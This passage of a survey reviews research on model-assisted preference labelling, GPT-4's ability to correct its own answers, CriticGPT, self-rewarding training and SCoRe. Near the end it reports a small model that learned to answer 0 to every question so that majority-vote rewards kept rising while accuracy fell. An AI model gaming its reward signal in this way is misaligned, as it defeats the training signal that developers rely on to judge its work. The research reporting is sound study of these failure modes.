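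Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for the model's mistakes more directly. They used Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and OpenAI's summary comparisons, and their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The pairs are sorted by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the label is flipped automatically. People label the next pairs up, where it disagrees less strongly.
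4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels that the old reward model agreed with. The doubtful ones are left out at first.
5. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

The sorting works because a reward model learns the most common patterns in its labels. If GPT-4o labels most easy pairs correctly, its occasional mistakes conflict with those patterns and end up near the bottom of the ranking.

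People labelled 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. This raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. The researchers then trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the SFT model:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
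| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels, cleaned up | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

How the human labels were used mattered as much as how they were chosen. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels on the dialogue data, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without any human labels, it reached 75.7%. A version that added a few thousand correct human labels but neither repeated them nor left out doubtful model labels reached only 75.8%, with many wrong labels still in its training data.

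The 6% and 7% are probably too optimistic, however, because Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels. They took the "human" labels from existing datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, and flipped those it disagreed with (25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries). They did this because the original labels contained many mistakes, which tended to fall among the pairs that the method sends to people. Real annotators would make mistakes on those pairs too. Labels corrected by one reward model are also easier for another to learn, which favours a method built on reward models.

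Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and model labelling on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million pairs, had people carefully verify a small part of them, and used the verified labels to guide models in labelling and filtering the rest. They trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the about 26 million pairs that remained. One of them is the Skywork model that has the highest RewardBench 2 score on Malik and colleagues' list. In their tests, both the careful curation and the amount of data contributed to the models' performance.

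### Unanimous and split verdicts

A cheaper way to find doubtful labels is to check whether several models agree. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each choose the better of two corrections of an ungrammatical sentence, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed.

To check this filter, four people judged 50 of the unanimous pairs and 50 on which the models had split two to one. At least three of the four agreed on a winner for 31 of the unanimous pairs (62%) and 19 of the split ones (38%). Where they agreed, the models' choice matched theirs on 24 of the 31 unanimous pairs (77.4%) and 11 of the 19 split ones (57.9%). The difference in how often people agreed is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but with so few pairs, the difference in how often the models matched them could easily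 be chance.

On a larger existing set of human judgements, unanimous labels matched the human choice 83.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% for majority votes and 80.5% for the best single model. Keeping only unanimous labels therefore improves accuracy only modestly, and in the smaller test nearly a quarter of them still disagreed with the human judgements.

It may seem obvious to send the split pairs to people. But people failed to agree on 31 of the 50, so a single human label on such a pair would often record one person's taste. Liu, Shi and Sun give a formula that helps to explain which pairs are worth the money. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to:

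p(1 − p) × (difference between the answers)²

Here p is the probability that one answer wins, and the difference is measured in the features that the reward model uses. A label on a pair with a 95% favourite is worth less than a fifth as much as a label on an evenly matched pair with the same difference. But a label on two nearly identical answers is worth almost nothing, even though they are evenly matched. The best pairs to label differ clearly in features that the reward model has not yet learned how to weight.

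Human labels are most useful where the model labeller is probably wrong and a careful person can spot the error. Good candidates for human labelling are examples where the model's label conflicts with the reward model, and questions that the model labeller fails to answer correctly. Difficult questions may need an expert instead of a crowd worker.

The developer should also spend part of the budget on a random sample of all pairs, including those on which every model agrees, because targeted labels don't show how often the other labels are wrong. If the developer also wants to use the targeted labels for a statistical correction, every pair must have a known chance of going to a person. Each pair a person labels is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a pair with a 50% chance counts twice and one with a 2% chance counts fifty times.

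## Whether GPT-4 corrects its own answers when prompted

Peng and colleagues gave two reasons for trusting GPT-4's labels: it judges answers accurately, and it can identify and fix its own mistakes. The evidence so far concerns only the first. If the second is true, users could get better answers just by asking GPT-4 to check its work. Developers could also pair each draft with its revision to get a preference label without a separate comparison, much as OpenAI did with its hallucination pairs.

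Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model reviews and revises its own answer without external feedback, which is information from outside the model, such as a failed test, a retrieved document or the correct answer. Much of the disagreement about self-correction comes from papers that mention only in passing that the model received external feedback.

### The four papers behind the claim

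Peng and colleagues cited four papers. Two appeared before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Constitutional AI* (2022) is Anthropic's paper on training with written principles, and *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) is by some of the same Microsoft researchers. The other two appeared in the month of the release. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had models criticise and rewrite their own answers. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) used a similar loop to operate web pages and solve reasoning problems.

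| Paper | Model that revised its answers | Tasks | Help from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | Anthropic's own models | Harmful requests | None, apart from the written principles |
| *Check Your Facts and Try Again* | ChatGPT | News chat, customer service, questions about Wikipedia | Retrieved documents and a check against them |
| Madaan and colleagues | GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Seven tasks, from dialogue to maths | None in the main tests |
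| Kim and colleagues | GPT-3.5 for reasoning, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for web pages | Reasoning problems, web pages | The correct answer for reasoning, the state of the page and a format check for web pages |

*Constitutional AI* is about making answers less harmful, which is a different skill from finding arithmetic errors. In *Check Your Facts and Try Again*, a program retrieves documents, ChatGPT writes a reply, and the program measures how many words the reply shares with the relevant source. If the overlap is too low, the program sends ChatGPT a stock message that the reply is inconsistent with the retrieved knowledge, and ChatGPT tries again. The researchers also had ChatGPT criticise its own replies. On news chat, the documents alone raised the overlap score from 26.7 to 35.0, and the feedback raised it to 36.4. On customer service, the scores were 31.3, 34.1 and 37.4. ChatGPT can evidently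 use evidence and a hint that something is wrong, but we can learn little from the experiment about whether it would have noticed the problem unaided.

For the reasoning problems, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find problems with its previous answer and then improve it, up to twice, stopping as soon as the answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.4%. When they didn't use the correct answer to decide when to stop, it fell to 72.8%. Accuracy fell on seven of their eight test sets, by as much as 18.5 points on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. These results are in the appendix of a revised version from November 2023, so Peng and colleagues may not have seen them.

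Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on some of the web tasks, where it often did better than GPT-3.5. On a task that involves clicking the right tab, for example, the success rate was 100% with GPT-4, up from 74% with GPT-3.5. But they removed the self-criticism steps only in tests with GPT-3.5, so the improvement could simply mean that GPT-4 is the better model.

That leaves Self-Refine as the only one of the four that tested GPT-4 on its own mistakes without outside help.

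### What Self-Refine did

The method uses a single model and no training:

1. The model answers a request.
2. It reads the request and its answer, and writes feedback. The prompt contains examples of feedback that point to a specific phrase or line and suggest a concrete change.
3. It rewrites the answer, with all the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to four times, or stops earlier if the feedback calls for no further changes.

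In one example, a model writes a program that uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. After feedback that the loop is slow and a suggestion to use the formula N(N+1)/2, the model uses the formula in its next draft. The first program was correct, so the model improved it without having to find an error.

With GPT-4, Madaan and colleagues report these results, which come from a revision made in May 2023, the month after Peng and colleagues cited the paper:

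| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine | Measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 | Comparisons won |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | Comparisons won |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 | Comparisons won |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | Variables with suitable names |
| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 | Concepts included |
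| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | Programs improved |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 | Correct answers |

The gains in the top three rows look bigger than they are. Madaan and colleagues count the conversation result as an improvement of 49 points, but drafts and revisions were compared head to head, so two equally good sets would each have won about half the time. GPT-4 also seems to have picked the winners. Still, when the researchers judged answers blind, they preferred the revised replies in 48% of cases and the drafts in 20%, and they also favoured the revised reviews and acronyms by wide margins.

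Extra attempts don't fully explain the preference for refined answers either. In a test with ChatGPT, people still preferred the refined answer when they compared it with four separate drafts at once.

On maths, by contrast, GPT-4 gained only 0.2 points, or about three questions out of 1,319. (Another table in the paper gives GPT-4 94.5% with Self-Refine, which doesn't match, but the gain over the starting method is still only about one point.) Madaan and colleagues say the gain was small because the models could not tell whether their working contained an error. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of problems. When the researchers let the models revise only the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%.

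Huang, Chen and colleagues later found a flaw in the task with the given concepts (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). The model was not clearly told to include every concept until the feedback step, when it was asked which ones were missing. In the original experiment, ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first draft covered 81.8% of them, and revising it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

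At least some of the apparent self-correction therefore came from GPT-4 following an instruction that the first prompt had left out. The same may be true of the conversation task, where the feedback rates replies on qualities such as how engaging they are. A user could ask for engaging replies at the start.

### The arithmetic of a second look

A revision can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils, the new accuracy is:

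a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then fixes 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, its accuracy drops to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78. The model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but its accuracy drops because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

Revision helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than ad, or equivalently if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a):

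| First accuracy | Fixing rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | Same as the spoiling rate |
| 80% | 4 times the spoiling rate |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 19 times |

The better the model, the harder it is to raise its accuracy by having it review its answers. Its remaining mistakes are also likely to be on harder questions, which should lower c.

If an experiment uses the correct answer as feedback and stops revising whenever the model is right, d in the formula is zero and the accuracy becomes a + (1 − a)c. This is never lower than a, however badly the model judges its own work.

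### Reasoning without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4 answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in the prompt. In one version, the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop, as Kim and colleagues had. In the other, GPT-4 decided whether to keep its answer.

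| GPT-4's accuracy | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| Up to two revisions, stopping when correct | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |
| One revision, no answer key | 91.5% | 79.5% | 49.0% |
| Two revisions, no answer key | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 initially answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly. With the answer key, it fixed 4 of its 9 wrong answers. Without the key, it finished with 178 correct answers, 13 fewer than it started with. If it again fixed 4, it must have changed 17 of its 191 correct answers, or about 9%, to wrong ones.

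GPT-3.5 did much worse on CommonSenseQA, falling from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test are often somewhat relevant to the question, so a model prompted to revise its answer can easily switch to another that looks plausible. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7%, only slightly better than guessing again on the questions it had missed. Each question has five options, so keeping GPT-3.5's correct answers and guessing twice among the four remaining options for the rest would give 87.9%.

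The wording of the prompt causes part of the damage. Kim and colleagues' prompt, which Huang and colleagues mostly followed, tells the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked how much someone spends on yogurt in 30 days if they eat two a day and four cost $5. It started with the correct method, but when asked to find problems, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and ended with a wrong answer.

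Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The gentlest asked it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain. After two rounds, accuracy had gone from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a loss of one question in each set. Another prompt cost it 9.5 points on CommonSenseQA in the first round. A good prompt can evidently make a second look almost harmless, but none of them brought a gain. (Several of the smaller losses in these tests are only a few questions and could be chance.)

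One round of self-correction also takes three calls to the model instead of one, and simpler methods can make use of the same calls. With GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues compared a debate between several copies of the model with self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is taken as the final answer. With nine answers each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and self-consistency scored 88.2%. A revision method should therefore have to outperform self-consistency with the same number of answers, as well as the model's first draft.

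### Colouring graphs and stacking blocks

People who expect self-correction to work usually reason that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In graph colouring, the task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points share a colour. This is a good test of self-correction because finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires looking at each link in turn.

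Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, gave GPT-4 100 small networks with 10 to 17 points and about 24 links each. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 checked each of its own colourings and listed any clashes, which went back to it for another attempt, up to 15 times. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, used almost the same design for 100 problems in Blocksworld, where the model has to plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Both studies also replaced GPT-4's checks with those of a program that makes no mistakes:

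| Problems solved out of 100 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 16 | 40 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 1 | 55 |
| A reliable program checks them | about 40 | 88 |

In the colouring test, GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks but did not recognise any of these colourings as correct. In 39 cases it reported clashes between points that either had no link or had different colours, then replaced the correct colouring with a wrong one. The other correct colouring survived only because no attempts were left. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check 100 correct colourings, it accepted two.

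In Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite error. It approved 38 of its 45 wrong final plans and rejected only one of the 55 correct ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues write that self-criticism "appears to diminish" performance, especially compared with a reliable checker. But by their own figures, GPT-4 solved 15 more problems with self-criticism than with its first answer alone. The 38 approvals also make GPT-4 look like a worse checker than it was, because it had several chances to approve a wrong plan for each problem, and the final plans are the ones it approved. It wrote about 3.5 plans per problem, so it must have rejected about 2.5 before the last. Since more problems ended with a correct plan, at least some of those rejections were justified.

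The researchers point out that the gain may still come more from the extra attempts than from GPT-4's criticism. Stechly and colleagues tested this on colouring problems. They had GPT-4 write 15 separate answers to each problem without feedback, and the program picked out a correct one if there was any. This solved 40 problems, as many as the loop with the program's feedback. Their results also didn't differ significantly whether the program reported every clash, one clash or only that the answer was wrong.

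More detailed feedback may have helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld. It solved 37 of 50 problems when the checking program reported only that a plan was wrong, and 43 when the program also reported the first error. Valmeekam and colleagues treat this difference as minimal, but 50 problems are too few to rule out a useful benefit.

These failures count less against GPT-4 as a preference labeller than as a corrector of its own answers. A checker that rejects almost everything is useless for deciding when to stop revising, but it could still rank two answers correctly if it found more fault with the worse one. GPT-4 did point to real clashes more often when a colouring contained more of them.

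### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model could fail at self-correction because it can't find its mistakes or because it can't repair them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They released BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of step-by-step solutions written by a language model for five kinds of task, such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. The model under test must find the first wrong step.

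The models did poorly at finding mistakes. But when Tyen and colleagues told them where the mistake was, they could correct it, and their results improved on all five tasks. A small classifier trained on mistakes from other kinds of task located errors better than a prompted large model did. The researchers conclude that finding the mistake is the bottleneck. Part of the gain may have come from telling the model which solutions were wrong, which, like an answer key, keeps it from changing correct ones.

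In *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 repairs its own faulty programs. Replacing GPT-4's explanation of the fault with a human programmer's made the repair 1.58 times as likely to succeed. GPT-4's explanations were inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers' explanations. GPT-4's own explanations therefore limited how well it repaired programs.

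Madaan and colleagues found something similar when they examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine had failed on maths or code. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model carried out good advice badly. In these cases, the feedback more often failed to suggest the right fix than to locate the error, so the distinction between finding and fixing errors may be too simple.

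*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) measured how often GPT-4 could correct solutions known to be wrong. GPT-4 corrected 217 (8.0%) of its own 2,696 wrong solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions much harder than GSM8K. On the same kind of problem, it corrected 26.9% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 37.5% of those made by Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model.

GPT-4 gets the easier problems right, so its mistakes come from harder problems than the other models' mistakes do. The researchers give this as a possible reason for the difference, which doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4 is blind to its own errors in particular. Whatever the reason, with a fixing rate of 8%, GPT-4 can improve its score only if it spoils very few correct solutions. If it had started with 50% of such problems right, it would have had to spoil fewer than 8% of its correct solutions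 to gain anything, and with 80% right, fewer than 2%.

### Which tasks allow self-correction

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this literature, sorts the conflicting results by task and by source of feedback. It finds that:

- no earlier study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks with feedback that came only from prompting a language model;
- self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available;
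- large-scale fine-tuning can teach a model to do it;
- a few kinds of task are unusually well suited to it.

Whether GPT-4 receives outside feedback explains most of the evidence about its self-correction. Its results in graph colouring and Blocksworld improved a great deal when a program checked its answers, but its results in maths and general reasoning stayed the same or got worse when it had only its own judgement to rely on. Programming often provides outside feedback, because a developer can run the tests and paste the error messages into the prompt.

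The exceptional tasks are harder to define. Huang and colleagues suggest that models can tell fairly well whether an answer is inappropriate or in the wrong style, even if they miss errors in reasoning. That would explain the results of *Constitutional AI* and most of Self-Refine's gains. Writing text that has to include certain words is another plausible example, since the model can check the draft for one word at a time. But a graph colouring can also be checked in small, simple steps, and GPT-4 failed at them. A task that is easy for a program to check may not be easy for a language model, so a developer has to measure the model's accuracy as a checker on each task.

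Averaging over tasks doesn't help much, because a model that improves its emails but makes its arithmetic worse may show no change on average. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction works in general is the wrong question, and analyses it task by task instead.

### Planted errors and reasoning models

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gets around the problem that GPT-4's mistakes come from harder questions by planting errors in a model's answers, across tasks of varying complexity. Choosing the errors makes it possible to check that the model knows enough to correct them. The paper finds that models often still fail to correct errors in their own answers, a failure it calls the self-correction blind spot.

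They argue that the blind spot comes from the human demonstrations in the training data. This makes sense, since example answers written by people rarely contain a mistake followed by "no, that's wrong". If so, the model can correct the error but was trained on few examples of corrections in the middle of an answer. Adding "Wait" after the error, which prompts the model to continue as if it were reconsidering, improved the results without further training.

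Planted errors differ somewhat from natural ones. A model that makes a mistake by itself may do so because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which the word "Wait" will not supply. The blind spot therefore explains some failures of self-correction, such as an uncorrected slip in simple arithmetic, better than it explains GPT-4's 8% on competition problems.

Reasoning models seem to have got better at finding errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated Tyen and colleagues' test with several of these models and interpreted the results as a sign that they are developing the ability to identify errors and reason about them. The paper also interrupted the models' own reasoning in seven ways, some harmless and some meant to mislead them, to test whether they would recover. This second test is closer to self-correction than BIG-Bench Mistake, because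 the mistakes in BIG-Bench Mistake come from another model's solutions.

These models do much of their correction before the user sees an answer. Asking them to check again may then help little, because the first answer is more often right and the remaining mistakes are ones they have already missed once. At 95% accuracy, a model would have to be 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong just to keep its accuracy from falling.

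Smaller models struggle to correct their reasoning even when they are given the right answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tests whether they can then find and repair their errors, and argues that a model that can't is unlikely to manage without the answer. In both the ordinary chat models and the reasoning models it studies, accuracy falls once the reasoning grows beyond a certain length. That does not prove that the extra reasoning causes the errors, because models also tend to write more about problems they find difficult. But it is a reason not to assume that models correct their answers better when they reason for longer.

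## Training models to criticise and correct their own work

Prompts alone rarely get GPT-4 to find its own mistakes in maths and reasoning. A prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, and its developers had trained it mainly to write answers rather than review them. From 2024, several groups trained models specifically to criticise, score or revise answers. Some of the results are much better, but they depend heavily on who or what judges the model's criticism during training.

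### CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually code, and comments on specific lines. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it with RLHF, using critiques instead of ordinary answers.

To compare two critiques, a labeller has to know which of the reported bugs are real and which real bugs the critiques missed. On ordinary code, contractors often disagreed about this. OpenAI therefore had them insert the bugs themselves:

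1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic three times to check that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the edited code, along with their own description of the bug.
4. OpenAI runs RLHF on the rankings as usual.

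When CriticGPT is in use, a search procedure generates 28 critiques of each answer, adds a bonus for each comment to the critique's reward-model score, and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus leads to longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

Most of the training data contained inserted bugs, so the researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural mistakes that earlier labellers had found in ChatGPT's code. Contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them:

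| Comparison | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person using CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The people writing critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. This test may favour them slightly, because it includes only bugs that a person had already caught. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. The researchers estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many of these bugs without the special training.

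OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that CriticGPT invents bugs less often than ChatGPT but more often than people do, and calls the rate "still quite high". Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique could delete comments they disagreed with. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms. Some false alarms remained, and the paper notes that labellers sometimes make mistakes after reading about an invented problem.

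The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a convincing but false criticism could also have lowered a rating.

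In the experiment closest to preference labelling, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, without running either program. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to find pairs this difficult, and the critic could not spot the bugs in them. The researchers also never trained a policy on labels from people who had used CriticGPT, so its effect on the model RLHF produces is unknown.

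### A model that labels its own training data

CriticGPT learned from people's rankings throughout. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to get by with far fewer human labels by having a model label its own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which they had checked against human rankings. Each round of self-training then works as follows:

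1. A separate chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It scores each answer from 0 to 5, adding a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and takes the average.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

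In the results below, judging accuracy is the share of pairs of human-ranked answers that the model put in the same order as people had:

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human-written answers only | – | – | 65.1% |
| Also trained on judging examples | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-training | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
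| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

Judging accuracy rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came from the judging examples, before any self-training. The other three points came from the self-training rounds, even though these added no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge.

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and these figures are not corrected for length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later models did better, though the researchers may also favour long answers. Maths and reasoning improved less than other subjects, and the score on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

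*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also tested self-training, but with more control over answer length, starting from Llama 3 8B. It chose the shortest of the similarly high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. Over four rounds, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, while the average length barely changed. Longer answers therefore can't explain all of the benefit, although the evaluator was still a GPT-4 model.

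The fourth of those rounds added only 0.6 points. The paper attributes this kind of stall to training that improves the model's answers but neglects its judging. In a second version, the model therefore also compared pairs of its own judgements, chose the one it rated more accurate, and trained on those preferences. This version reached 39.4%. However, the two versions were less than a point apart after three rounds, and the second version trained on judgements only in the first two rounds, so the evidence that better judging prevented the stall is rather weak.

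### The generation–verification gap

A model can learn from its own labels even though they contain no new information about the world. When it answers the same question many times, some answers will be better than others. If the model can tell which are better, training can make them more common.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain in this way. They have it answer each question 128 times, check its own answers and keep the ones that pass. The generation–verification gap is then:

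gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability a, and its check passes a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the answers it keeps is:

at / (at + (1 − a)f)

With a = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, this is 69%, so the gap is 9 points. If the check also passes 90% of the wrong answers, the accuracy stays at 60% and the gap is zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement: 9 points out of 40, or 23%, in the first example. They calculate it for each question and then average the results.

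The gap varies widely between tasks and models. On factual questions it was below one point for every Qwen2 model tested, including the largest, which answered 41% of them correctly. A model that can't answer a factual question usually can't identify the correct answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen2 model was right only 8.8% of the time but had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller ones had almost none. In maths, the smallest models generally had no positive gap. With some checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute.

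When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the strength of the checker and shrank with the strength of the model that wrote the answers. GPT-4's labels should therefore be more useful for training a weaker model than for training GPT-4. The models also scored their own answers generously, most often giving them 10 on a scale of 1 to 10.

This doesn't rule out self-labelling. The PaLM 2 policy that improved with scores from its own starting checkpoint must have had a useful gap on helpfulness. But when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the answers they had kept, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of different sizes. The answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at a question, the trained model was less likely than before to get at least one right, perhaps because the check had rejected rare but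 correct answers.

### Why self-training stalls or collapses

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for the stall in self-rewarding. As the model improves, its best and worst answers become closer in quality, so it learns less from the preference pairs. Models stall at different times. With a related method from *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025), two models with 8 billion parameters became slightly worse in the fourth round, while a Qwen model was still improving.

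Researchers have studied collapse, which is worse than a stall, most closely in training by majority vote. In this method, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that this will work as long as the majority is right more often than a single answer.

Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can work at first even when that answer is usually wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards in reinforcement learning, describes a case in which the most common answer was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the model gives ten answers, of which two agree on the same wrong number, one is right, and the other seven are all different and wrong. The two matching answers wrongly get a reward and the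 right answer wrongly gets none, but the other seven correctly get none, so only three of the ten rewards are mistaken.

As training makes the answers more alike, this protection disappears. In one run covered by the review, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A small Qwen model answering a question about a sugar solution calculated the correct mass of 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 to other questions too, which made every vote unanimous.

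In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that performance rose and then fell with every reward they tested that was based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Such rewards make the model more certain of what it already tends to answer, which helps only if those answers are mostly right. The study did not test self-rewarding with preference labels, so its results may not fully apply to that method. A more hopeful theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), proves that, under its assumptions, the error in iterative self-rewarding shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. It attributes this partly to the model's growing internal consistency, but consistency does not guarantee correct answers, since the model that always answered 0 was also perfectly consistent.

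### Learning to revise with reinforcement learning

One could also train a model to revise its answers by showing it examples of successful corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths, then developed a method called SCoRe that worked better. In their tests, the model answers a question, is told there might be an error, and answers again without any feedback on whether its first answer was right.

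| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus examples where both answers were right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
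| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training models to imitate example corrections failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made, so it became better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the trained models often learned to leave their answers almost unchanged.

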